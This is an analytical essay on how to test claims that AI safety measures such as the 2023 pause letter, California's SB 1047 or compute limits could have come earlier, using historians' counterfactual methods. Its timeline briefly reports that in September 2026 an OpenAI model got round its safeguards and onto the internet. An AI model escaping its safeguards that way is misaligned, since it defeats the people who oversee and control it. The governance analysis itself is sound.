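# Could AI safety measures have been adopted earlier? How to test claims about missed chances in AI governance

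## What it means to say that a safety measure could have come earlier

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and company rules by which people try to control how others build and use artificial intelligence. People often disagree about whether a law, a treaty or a halt in development could have come years before it did. Both sides are making counterfactual claims, which are claims about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Historians and political scientists have long tested such claims in their own fields, and their methods also apply to AI.

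The best-known example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival. The letter called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the developers carried on.

On one account, the world wasted a real chance to pause AI development. The open letter, posted for forum discussion under *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies before and that "We can do so here". The Future of Life Institute later complained that the companies had admitted the danger and then, if anything, sped up. On another account, there was no such chance. *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (Bailey, 2023) called the pause a bad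 idea that would not work anyway. Marcus had signed the letter, but in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic* he still thought a moratorium was obviously out of reach in the near term because the apparent economics of AI were too seductive.

People on these two sides may be disagreeing about different things. A few terms and dates help explain why.

### Terms and dates

In this field, a laboratory is a company or institute that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These three are also businesses with very large markets. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, for example, had more than 100 million users within about two months of its release, according to Murray (2023).

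A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 and is not one now. The threshold in a rule for "frontier models" therefore rises as the technology improves, while a rule for "anything more powerful than GPT-4" has a fixed threshold and covers more systems every year.

Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train or run a model. It is often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Regulators like compute because they can count it, while there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Training a large model takes many specialised chips, and buying and running them leaves records such as orders and electricity bills. The most expensive and time-consuming stage of training is pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.

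A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing some class of AI system, by choice or by law. Pauses differ in what they halt and how long they last. A laboratory can hold back a release without halting training. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company held back its Mythos model for four months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* includes the option of pausing only until a government has set up a regulator. The essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that lawmakers later turned into indefinite bans.

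Loose use of the word "pause" causes confusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), a forum member, posted that passage under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei's two statements are consistent if he meant that a general halt across companies and countries is infeasible. Anthropic's delay was much smaller, and UA.News noted in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that the company's smaller research runs continued. But someone who quotes only one of the statements could present Amodei as either a supporter or an opponent of pausing.

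These are the events that come up most often:

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
- 2021: former OpenAI employees, Amodei among them, found Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its letter.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
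- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models.
- January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Biden's order.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law.
- July 2026: 1,224 employees of frontier companies ask the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development.
- September 2026: OpenAI delays training its most powerful models after one of them gets round its safeguards and onto the internet.
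- November 2026: Anthropic announces that it has delayed pretraining until at least January, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported.

### Three meanings of "could"

A claim that a safety measure could have come earlier may be about objective conditions, meaning what the technology, resources, institutions and law of the time allowed, whether or not anyone knew it. It may be about contemporary perceptions, meaning what the people involved believed, feared and considered at the time, as far as the record shows. Or it may be about political feasibility, meaning how likely those with the power to adopt and keep the measure were to do so, given their interests, rivals and institutions.

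In a hypothetical riverside village, a flood drowns several people in the lower street one night in 1980. The next year, the council installs a siren triggered by a gauge upstream. A survivor says the council could have done this in 1975.

The first questions are about objective conditions: whether the council could have bought such a gauge in 1975, whether a telephone line ran far enough up the valley to carry the signal, whether there was money, and whether the law let a village council spend it on flood warnings. None of these conditions depends on what anybody in the village knew. We will assume that all of them were met.

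The councillors may still never have heard of such a gauge, or may have wrongly believed that the law left flood warnings to the county. A historian would look for evidence of this in minutes, letters and newspapers from 1975, and would put less trust in what the councillors said after the flood, when they knew the outcome. A mistake about the law would explain why nobody made a proposal, but it would not have changed what the law allowed.

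Now suppose instead that all five councillors knew about the gauge and understood the law, but three of them owned hotels in the lower street and feared that a siren would tell guests that the street floods. Sirens were on sale in 1975, but the council would almost certainly not have bought one, because the purchase needed three votes and had only two. This obstacle is one of political feasibility. Political feasibility also includes the chance that a later council would have taken the siren down, as Trump undid Biden's order some fifteen months after Biden signed it.

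The three are distinct, but they affect one another. If the two willing councillors assume they would lose the vote, they won't call one, and nobody learns whether a hotel owner might have given way. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that in AI, too, overconfidence in one's own powerlessness can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* goes further and blames the industry, which it says has convinced itself and much of Washington that nobody can stop AI. Both pieces are advocacy, and a belief that something is hopeless can be correct. Still, anyone testing a claim that a measure was impossible should ask how far people's belief that it was impossible made it so.

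### Sorting the claims about 2023

PauseAI's own case mixes different kinds of evidence. Its evidence about objective conditions is that one company (ASML) makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, one (TSMC) manufactures the chips and one (Nvidia) designs them. This is slightly overstated, since Google designs its own AI chips, but the industry is concentrated enough that a determined government could have started with these few companies if it wanted to track who was assembling enough compute for a giant training run. PauseAI also cites polls in which almost 70% of the public supports a pause. These are only weak evidence of political feasibility, because the respondents did not run the laboratories or sit in Congress.

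The employees state in their July 2026 letter, which Zvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. This is consistent with the claim about chips, because a concentrated supply chain makes it easier to build a system for tracking compute but doesn't mean that anybody had built one. A government might have been unable to enforce a pause in March 2023, but able to if it had begun work several years earlier. Anyone who says a measure "could" have come earlier should therefore give the date from which they imagine people acting differently.

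*Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Musk, who signed the 2023 letter, as saying in June 2023 that he had never expected agreement to a pause. This is good evidence of what one prominent signatory said he had believed, less than three months after the letter, but poor evidence that he was right. Marcus's remark about seductive economics is more useful for judging feasibility because he names a cause that others can check.

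Claims that something was obvious need particular care when people make them afterwards. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote of the peak of public worry in 2023–2024, when in his view some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, that "It was clear even then that a backlash was inevitable". This leaves open who saw it coming. If he or others predicted a backlash in writing in 2023, that would settle what they perceived. His recollection from January 2026 can't settle it, however honest, because by then he knew about the backlash.

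Amodei has another argument about 2023 that people could easily file in the wrong place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down made little sense then because there was no good answer to the question of what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Whatever its merits, this is an argument about whether a pause would have been useful. One can accept all of it and still think that a pause was possible. (One can also reply that the time could have gone into building the very tools that the employees found missing in 2026, which would not have required dangerous models to study.)

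### Four possible findings

Once a researcher has looked at conditions, perceptions and feasibility, the result will usually be one of these, here with the village to illustrate:

1. The measure was impossible. No gauge on sale in 1975 could send a signal down the valley, and a siren would have sounded only once the water was in the street.
2. The measure was possible, but nobody thought of it. The gauge was in the catalogues, and in the council's papers the historian finds not a word about flood warnings.
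3. People considered the measure and rejected it. A councillor proposed a siren, the hotel owners explained what it would do to bookings, and the council dropped the matter.
4. Somebody attempted it and narrowly lost. One hotel owner had promised his vote if the siren could go in the church tower, out of sight of the guests, and the priest's letter offering the tower arrived the day after the meeting.

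"Narrowly" is the easiest word to misuse. A defeat is narrow if some small and plausible change would have reversed it, and a vote of three to two may not meet that test. If all three opponents had their savings in the lower street, the proposal might have lost by the same margin every year for a decade. Likewise, a bill that falls to a governor's veto lacked only one signature, but that doesn't show how close the governor came to signing it.

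Each finding also applies only to a particular measure, actor and date, so a claim that "AI safety" in general could or could not have come earlier is too broad to mean much. For example, a treaty may have been impossible in the same month that a laboratory considered delaying a release and decided against it.

### Why the difference matters

The most obvious reason to distinguish these cases is to decide who is to blame. If the council considered the siren and rejected it, the survivors can blame the people who rejected it and object to their reasons. If nobody thought of it, the survivors can only complain that the councillors should have, which depends on what a careful person in their position would have known. If it was impossible, nobody deserves blame for failing to install it in 1975, although whoever decided a few years earlier not to run the telephone line further up the valley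 might. For the safety tools missing in 2026, we can likewise ask whether anyone is to blame for decisions made in earlier years.

Each finding also calls for a different response. If a measure was impossible because a necessary tool didn't exist, the sensible response is to build such tools before anyone needs them. If nobody thought of the measure, the remedy is more research and wider reading. If powerful people considered and rejected it, better research may change nothing, and the task is to change what they stand to lose.

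The lesson to draw from a failed safety measure depends on whether it could have been adopted. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that the release of ChatGPT had opened a policy window, a short period in which attention, a ready proposal and political support coincide, and that safety advocates had tried to achieve too much in it. He thought they should have used it to found and protect expert bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes, and left most binding rules until the dangers were more tangible. That is good advice if binding rules were out of reach in 2023 and 2024. If they failed narrowly, the lesson could equally be to push harder, and Leicht accepted that advocates who saw this as their only chance should, if anything, have pushed further. He also conceded that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, with no smaller accidents first to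 open another window.

The distinction is also useful to forecasters. A measure that narrowly failed will not necessarily pass next time, because a failed attempt changes the conditions for the next one, and observers disagree about whether it makes success more or less likely. Axios, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), judged that the organisers of the pause letter had failed to win a pause but had made it more normal to voice deep fears about AI. Leicht thought the fight over SB 1047 left the bill's opponents organised, acquainted with one another and sure of their best lines of attack.

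Feasibility can also change within months. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of the leading laboratories supported a slowdown but Trump opposed it, and guessed that it would not happen. By the end of November, Lotz was reporting that calls for restrictions were growing and that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift. No coordinated slowdown had followed, so Alberto's guess still stood, but a forecaster who assumed Trump's opposition was permanent would have missed these signs of change.

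That September, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, CBS News asked Amodei about slowing down if China would not. He raised the idea of an international speed limit on AI progress and said he didn't know whether it was possible. The obstacle he named, the military advantage of pulling ahead, is a matter of political feasibility. In his essay he had also mentioned the difficulty of verifying that other countries comply, which depends largely on what inspectors and their instruments can detect. Diplomacy might reduce the first obstacle without making compliance any easier to verify.

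## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim "AI could have been regulated sooner" is almost impossible to refute because it leaves out who would have regulated AI, how, and when. If a critic shows that Congress would never have passed a licensing law in 2023, the speaker can reply that he meant California, or a promise between companies, or 2019. A testable version specifies the actor, the act, the date, the result, and how the act would have produced that result.

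SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, can serve as an example. A researcher might rewrite the claim in stages:

1. California could have regulated AI sooner.
2. California could have enacted SB 1047.
3. Governor Newsom could have signed SB 1047 in September 2024.
4. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, the developers of the largest models would have had to write safety plans and follow them.
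5. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, the developers of the largest models would have had to write safety plans and follow them, and because of this at least one developer would have held back a model that it actually released in 2025.

The part of the claim that begins with "if" is the antecedent, which describes an imagined change to the past. The consequent is the result that supposedly follows. Version 5 may well be false, but unlike version 1, it can be checked. A critic can look up which models came out in 2025, what tests the developers ran on them, and whether the bill would have required more.

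The CIA ran an exercise of this kind after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, one of its officers, who had spied for the Soviet Union. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) recounts how a team of counterintelligence experts thought up specific procedures the agency might have had in place and asked which would have exposed Ames earlier. The team could answer with some precision because it knew a great deal about Ames's motives and behaviour and about how his Soviet handlers worked. Even with that knowledge, it could not have answered as precisely if it had asked only whether "better security" would have exposed him earlier.

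### Three claims in one

Version 5 leads naturally to the claim people usually care about, that the world missed a chance to be safer. This claim has three parts: California could have adopted the bill, the law would have lasted, and it would have reduced the risk from AI. Each part needs its own evidence. To test whether California could have adopted the bill, a researcher would look at the votes, the lobbying and what the governor said and wrote. The law's survival would have depended on the courts, later elections and whether Congress overrode it. To test whether the law would have reduced risk, the researcher must compare what developers did without it with what they would have done under it.

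Biden's executive order on AI shows why these parts need separate tests. He adopted it and it lasted about fifteen months, but we can't tell from either fact whether it made anyone safer.

People who argue about 2023 are often discussing different parts of the claim. Marcus's remark about seductive economics concerns adoption, and Amodei's argument about the extra time concerns benefit, so refuting one would not refute the other.

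The answers also affect one another, because the smallest change that gets a measure adopted may produce a version of it that doesn't last. Suppose that one of the three hotel owners on the village council had voted for the flood siren in 1975. The council would have approved it by one vote, and the hotel owners might have won that vote back at the next election. If the whole village had wanted a siren, later councils would have been much less likely to remove it, but a historian would have to imagine far more changes to the past.

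### Weber's objective possibility

In a 1905 essay, the German sociologist Max Weber described how historians can decide whether one event caused another when they can't rerun history. They imagine one component of the past as different and ask whether they would still expect the same outcome. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, a philosophical paper on this method, quotes Weber on how to form that expectation. Historians break the situation into parts small enough that each falls under an "empirical rule", a generalisation from experience about what tends to follow from what.

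Weber called the result a judgement of "objective possibility". It is objective in the sense that other people can check the facts and the rules behind it, however easy or hard they find it to picture the scene. (Weber's term covers more than the objective conditions of the previous section, since the facts may include what people believed and how they usually behaved.)

For the siren, the historian imagines that the council had installed it in 1975 and asks whether the people in the lower street would have survived the flood of 1980. The answer depends on how long water takes to travel from the gauge to the street, how often sirens of that make failed, and how many people would have gone back to bed after hearing the alarm. Engineers can measure the travel time, the manufacturer's repair records give evidence about the failure rate, and other villages with sirens give evidence about how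 people respond. The answer will still be uncertain, but two historians who disagree about it can find out which part they disagree about.

Weber said little about how the historian should make the imagined change in the first place, and later writers have disagreed about it.

### Plausible worlds and miracles

The American philosopher David Lewis proposed bringing the antecedent about by a small "miracle". We suppose that the laws of cause and effect fail briefly, just enough for the event to happen, and we leave the earlier past unchanged. Lewis discussed a case in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. Lewis's standard answer is that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would not help, because the quarrel still happened. But someone might object that Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack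 would help. Philosophers call this reasoning "backtracking", and Lewis allowed it only in special contexts.

Historians often backtrack. The same philosophical paper describes how Yuen Foong Khong examined the claim that Britain should have confronted Hitler at Munich in 1938. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, was too sure of his policy of appeasement to confront Hitler, so Khong asked whether somebody else could have held the office. He found that Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill all favoured a harder line and were well enough placed to have become prime minister. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein used the same method to reject the claim that President Kennedy could have prevented the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by warning the Soviet Union earlier. Kennedy had no reason to issue a warning at that point because he had no reason to suspect that missiles were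 coming.

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, distinguishes plausible-world counterfactuals, where one can easily imagine the antecedent happening and explain how, from miracle counterfactuals, which lack such an explanation. Levy's example of a miracle counterfactual is the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. Whatever could have made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could credit the resulting peace to democracy.

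Only a plausible counterfactual can show that somebody missed a chance. Implausible ones are still useful for working out what a theory implies and for catching double standards. For example, someone who condemns one company for releasing a model can ask whether they would feel the same if a company they admired had released it.

A researcher can save work by first supposing that a safety measure was adopted by a miracle, with no cause, and asking how much good it would have done. Suppose that every laboratory in the world had stopped training its largest models for six months in March 2023. Imagining this pause is no evidence that anybody could have achieved one. But if even this perfect pause would have done little good, a researcher who wants to know whether the world missed a chance to be safer needn't study the politics for months. This shortcut has a limit, because the effects of an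 act can depend on how it comes about. Lebow and Stein noted that Moscow might have responded differently to an American air strike on the missile sites in Cuba that killed a few hundred Soviet soldiers than to a full invasion that overthrew Fidel Castro and killed or wounded tens of thousands of Soviet troops. Similarly, a pause that followed a frightening accident would probably have left behind stricter laws than one that a few executives arranged among themselves.

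### Clarity, and the price of detail

Levy's article contains the most useful checklist for plausible-world counterfactuals. It builds on rules that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin set out in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, first published in 1996 (Tetlock and Belkin (2020) is the current electronic edition). Their rules were clarity, minimal rewrite, cotenability, consistency with established theory, consistency with established statistical findings, and "projectability", which means the generalisations behind a counterfactual must also hold in new cases. Levy treats the last two as parts of the rule about theory and adds historical accuracy, closeness in time, attention to events that might push history back onto its old course, and comparison with rival counterfactuals. Lebow thought many of the criteria then in use were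 unrealistic and too restrictive, and argued that the method should depend on the purpose. Levy's list is best treated as a set of questions, since few historical claims would pass all eight tests.

Clarity comes first because the other tests depend on it. One example is the claim that the First World War would not have broken out if the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914. Levy points out that he could have survived in several ways. Gavrilo Princip might have fired and missed, or hit only the archduke's wife, Sophie, or there might have been no plot at all. Austria-Hungary would have reacted differently in each case. "No war" is just as unclear, since it could mean no war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or for the next several years. For a claim about SB 1047, one would have to specify whether Newsom signs the bill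 as it reached him or a weaker version, and whether the result would certainly or only probably have followed.

Detail has a price, though. The probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so each further step makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a researcher believes that SB 1047 would have made AI safer, and that this needed five things to happen:

- Newsom signs the bill.
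- The courts uphold it.
- Congress doesn't override it.
- The developers follow it in earnest.
- Their doing so prevents some harm.

If she gives each of the five steps a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have gone well, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Although she finds every step likely, the odds are roughly five to one against the whole story. For the story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 87%.

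The 17% applies only to this one path. If there were three independent ways for a law to make AI safer in those years, each with a 17% chance, the chance that at least one would have worked is about 42%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the same companies would have lobbied against all three laws, so the paths would not be independent. Vague claims such as "somebody could have done something" sound so convincing because they cover every path at once, including those that nobody has thought through. Levy advises settling for a moderate degree of detail.

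### Changing as little as possible

The minimal-rewrite rule is that the antecedent should alter as little of the actual past as possible. As in a laboratory experiment, a researcher who changes several things at once can't tell which of them made the difference. The rule applies only to the antecedent, because how much the outcome changes is what the researcher is trying to find out.

The weather, close elections, assassinations and battles that could have gone either way make good antecedents. For example, the Spanish Armada might have won in 1588 without an unexpected shift in the wind. Political systems and cultures make poor antecedents because they develop slowly and are connected to so much else. Levy adds that a rewrite of history is better the more likely the imagined event looked beforehand. The archduke's survival is excellent by that standard, since the plot was more likely to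 fail than to succeed.

The veto of SB 1047 looks like an ideal case at first, because one man could have signed instead. But historians also need to ask why people didn't choose the alternative. Levy says that an option counts as a minimal rewrite if leaders overlooked it through some accident, such as a message that went astray in a system that normally worked. It doesn't count if they passed it over because they thought it would cost too much or hurt them politically. The same reasoning applies to a veto. If Newsom had firm reasons for his decision, then to imagine him signing we have to imagine those reasons away, and they may have involved half the technology industry. If he was undecided until the last week, the rewrite is small. (Historians also dispute whether to count only alternatives that people at the time actually considered.)

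A tiny rewrite of history may still leave the outcome unchanged. The political scientist Frank Harvey concluded that the United States would probably have gone to war with Iraq even if Al Gore had won the presidential election of 2000, though many people believe otherwise. The antecedent requires only a small change, since a few incompletely punched ballots in Florida would have been enough to elect Gore. According to Levy, Harvey looked at Gore's own beliefs and those of his likely advisers, public opinion, the failures of American intelligence, and how Gore would have dealt with Saddam Hussein and allied leaders. Other scholars contest his conclusion, but anyone who wants to reject it has to answer evidence of this kind, and pointing out how close the election was does not do that.

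### Assumptions that can be true together

A counterfactual never changes just one thing. If Gore had been president, the cabinet and relations with Congress would also have been different. Researchers therefore have to make further assumptions. Cotenability is the requirement that all of these assumptions can be true together.

The standard example of a failure is from economic history. Robert Fogel tried to measure how much the railways had contributed to American growth by calculating how the economy would have developed without them. He supposed that other technologies would have taken their place, including more canals and an earlier motor car. Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars would also have been able to build railways, so Fogel could not assume cars without railways. Levy mentions that Fogel could have supposed that laws, financial rules or political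 pressure blocked the railways but not the cars. That would remove the contradiction, but Fogel would then have had to explain where this hostility to railways came from and what else it would have changed.

People who imagine a pause in 2023 can easily make the same mistake. Suppose someone claims that laboratories could have stopped at GPT-4 and spent the six months studying how more powerful models deceive people. This claim assumes both a pause and the models that the pause would have prevented. They could repair it by having researchers study GPT-4 itself, or by letting a few supervised laboratories train stronger models for research, but they would then be defending a different pause with different benefits.

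A less obvious case is the claim that companies would have agreed to a pause because there was still little money in AI, and that the government would have enforced it because voters were terrified of AI. Both could be true, but the abilities that frightened voters might well have been the same ones that attracted investors. Anyone making the claim should therefore explain how AI came to look both so dangerous and so unprofitable.

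### From the change to the result

There are no records of an imagined world, so Levy requires the link between antecedent and consequent to rest on generalisations that hold up in the real one. He admits that his own field, international relations, has few well-established laws, and he accepts more limited generalisations if they have independent support.

The argument about Munich shows how weak that support can be. When the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, threatened to walk out of the talks if Hitler meant to destroy Czechoslovakia, Hitler denied that he planned to annex any Czechs. Khong took this as a sign that Hitler responded to tough talk and might have backed down if Britain had been firm. But Hitler gave up nothing by denying it, and within months German troops had occupied the rest of the country. Khong's other argument, that a war in 1938 would have been no worse than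 the one that began in 1939, is stronger because it doesn't depend on Hitler backing down.

Someone may claim that AI companies would have followed SB 1047 worldwide because one set of rules is simpler than two. That is a generalisation about companies, and we can test it in other industries, for instance by checking how carmakers responded when California set stricter emission limits than other states. If the generalisation fails there, the claim about AI needs a better reason.

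The researcher must also get the facts right about the moment when the imagined world departs from the real one. For years after the Cuban missile crisis, former officials and many scholars held that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had shown more resolve beforehand. Lebow reports that evidence from the Gorbachev era suggested that Khrushchev in fact overestimated Kennedy's resolve, feared that Kennedy was about to invade Cuba, and sent the missiles secretly because he thought the American navy would stop them if he sent them openly. If that is right, a tougher Kennedy might have made matters worse. By the time this evidence appeared, the older belief had already influenced American policy, including, in Lebow's view, the intervention in Vietnam.

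Finally, the result should be close in time to the change. Victor Davis Hanson argued that Western civilisation owes its dominance to the Greek naval victory over Persia at Salamis in 480 BC. His argument has three links: without the Athenian leader Themistocles the Greeks would have lost the battle, without winning the battle they would have lost the war, and without winning the war Western culture would have died out early or become almost unrecognisable. Historians can argue about the first link using the width of the straits and the design of the ships. The last link covers some 2,500 years, in which many other events could have saved or destroyed Western culture. Likewise, a researcher may be able to say something useful about what a law signed in September 2024 would have changed by the end of 2025, but its effects by 2040 are mostly guesswork.

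### How history can return to its course

In 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and the United States escalated the Vietnam War soon afterwards. The United States might have escalated the war even without that attack. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you miss one, another comes along. Levy calls later events that would have brought history back to its original course "redirecting counterfactuals". In this case, the Vietcong could have attacked again, or the United States could have provoked an attack.

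Levy's best example again concerns 1914. Lebow had argued that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany by 1917 to give up its plans for a quick offensive and prepare to defend itself, making war much less likely. Levy objects that because this is quite plausible, German leaders could have foreseen it too, and would have had a strong motive to go to war before it happened.

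People who design restrictions on AI face the same difficulty. If a law limiting training runs takes effect in a year, developers have a reason to finish their largest runs before then. If only some companies pause, the others may catch up, which would give the companies that paused a reason to resume.

A rejected measure can also be partly adopted later. A year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed SB 53, a narrower law. An estimate of what was lost through the veto should therefore compare a California that had SB 1047 from 2024 with the actual California, which had no such law for a year and then had SB 53. Using a California that never regulated frontier models as the comparison would exaggerate the loss.

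The dispute over 1914 also illustrates Levy's last criterion, which is to test a counterfactual against its strongest rival. Peace and war were both plausible if the archduke had lived, so a researcher should put both stories through the same tests. Levy would begin by asking whether the other conditions that pushed Germany towards war in 1914 would have remained two or three years later. For SB 1047, the rival story might be that Newsom signs, the industry turns to Congress, and Congress overrides every state law on AI.

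### Whether small changes explain too little

The historian Paul Schroeder doubted that the minimal-rewrite rule would ever be of much use. He argued that a large change alters too much of the past for us to learn anything from it, while a small one alters too little to explain why things happened as they did.

Levy replies that small events sometimes have enormous consequences, and cites the assassination of 1914, the election of 2000 and various battles. He also points to research on path dependence, the tendency of early choices to become harder to reverse over time. And if a small change makes no difference, he says, we have learned something about the causes of the event.

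The last point is good, but two of his examples support it only weakly. Levy himself thinks that the world war would probably have come even if the archduke had lived, and Harvey thinks that the Iraq war would probably have come even under Gore. The assassination and Gore's defeat may have had other large effects, but they don't show that a small change would have prevented either war, so the battles are better evidence.

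Schroeder started from a different outcome and asked what changes would have been needed to reach it. Levy accepts this method as just as valid as making a small change and following its effects forward. For the First World War, Schroeder found that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult, and concluded that the war was unavoidable.

This approach suits the larger claims about AI, because no single decision would have produced a worldwide pause in 2023. A researcher can start from the pause and list everything that would have had to be different. If the list contains only one hesitant executive and a badly timed meeting, the world came close to a pause. The pause was far off if the list includes the views of most of Congress, the business plans of several companies and China's policy, even if each of these could have changed on its own.

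### Asking the question both ways

The wording of even a well-stated question can mislead. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when some kind of peaceful ending to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and also when all the more violent endings became impossible. These are logically the same question, since a peaceful ending is inevitable exactly when no violent one is possible.

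The experts still gave systematically different answers, even though the two questions were almost next to each other in the questionnaire. According to Lebow, they saw substantially more contingency, meaning more room for events to have gone another way, when asked about the violent alternatives. He rules out tiredness and boredom because these would have produced random differences, but the answers shifted in one direction.

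The experts' two answers can't both have been right, but the result doesn't show which was nearer the truth. Levy cites evidence that thinking about alternatives partly corrects for hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known. But vivid alternatives might also seem likelier than they were.

Tetlock also reported, in a 1998 paper subtitled *I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right*, that specialists in world politics tended to reject a near miss if it threatened their explanation of the past. They were more willing to accept one if it meant that an event they had wrongly predicted had almost happened. Both habits were stronger in experts who preferred simple and definite answers.

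Anyone who has spent years campaigning for or against AI regulation is likely to have the same weakness. One way to check for it is to ask every question both ways, preferably on different days, and write down the answers. For SB 1047, a researcher could first estimate how likely the bill was to fail when it reached the governor, and later estimate how likely it was at that point to become law. If she answers 80% and 35%, the two add up to 115%, and she has to decide which to lower and on what evidence. She can also compare her views of different bills. If she thinks SB 1047 very nearly became law, she should be equally willing to consider that SB 53 very nearly failed.

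## Establishing what was materially, technically and legally possible

Take the claim that in March 2023 the US government could have forbidden any training run larger than GPT-4's. Before a researcher asks whether anybody in power wanted such a limit, she should ask whether it could have worked if they all had. She can find most of the answer in price lists, statute books and chip specifications, using five questions:

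1. Was there something to restrict? An inspector must be able to tell the restricted thing from everything else, as he can with a chip above a certain speed.
2. Could anyone see it? A training run that fills a building with chips is easier to find than one in a university basement.
3. How many actors had to comply? A rule for five companies needs far less machinery than a rule for five thousand.
4. Who had legal authority over those actors?
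5. Did the tools for checking and enforcing the rule exist, or could somebody have built them in time?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, since a measure with nothing identifiable to restrict needs no further study. People most often go wrong on the question about tools, because they assume that if nobody had built a tool, nobody could have.

### What did not exist and what had not been built

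In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list the tools that a worldwide limit on training would need, including a registry of advanced chips, identity checks on people who buy compute, and chips with a built-in, tamper-proof cap on the number of operations. They concede that some of these tools, especially those that require new hardware, are not ready for use. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, which they say still has to be built. Barnett and Scher want a halt, and one of Al Ramiah's co-authors works for PauseAI. They would have liked to report that the tools were ready, so their admissions that much was missing deserve some trust.

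A limit may still have been possible before 2025. For a chip registry, manufacturers number their chips, sellers report the buyers, and inspectors visit the buildings where the chips are kept. None of this required a scientific discovery, and a government could have started a registry in 2015. It is much harder to engineer a chip that counts its own operations and stops at a quota, even when its owner tries to get around the quota. A few measures faced a hard constraint, meaning an obstacle that no effort could have removed. For example, no test in 2015 could have examined GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, because GPT-4 did not exist.

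When a tool could have been built but had not been, the researcher should estimate how long it would have taken to build and count back. If a registry takes two years to build, a limit that relied on one in March 2023 would have required a government to start work by March 2021, under the conditions and beliefs of that year. The missing registry was a soft constraint, one that made success less likely but could have shifted, only for a government that began early enough. A government that first thought of a registry in the week of the pause letter could not have built it in time.

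### A limit on large training runs at four dates

The table shows the conditions a hypothetical rule would have faced at four dates. The rule would ban training any model with more compute than the largest run known so far. The compute figures are later estimates, mostly by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. The numbers of organisations are rough guesses based on the cost.

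| Date | Largest known run (FLOP) | Who could have paid for it | Advanced chips | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ (AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind) | Hundreds of companies and universities | Nvidia the main designer, several advanced manufacturers | None |
| End of 2019 | About 2 × 10²³ (AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind) | Dozens of companies | Nvidia and Google the main designers, TSMC and Samsung the leading manufacturers | Outsiders' estimates from published papers |
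| October 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM, Google) | Perhaps twenty companies | Much the same, with TSMC further ahead | The same, plus licences for exports to China |
| March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4, OpenAI) | Perhaps ten companies | The same | The same |

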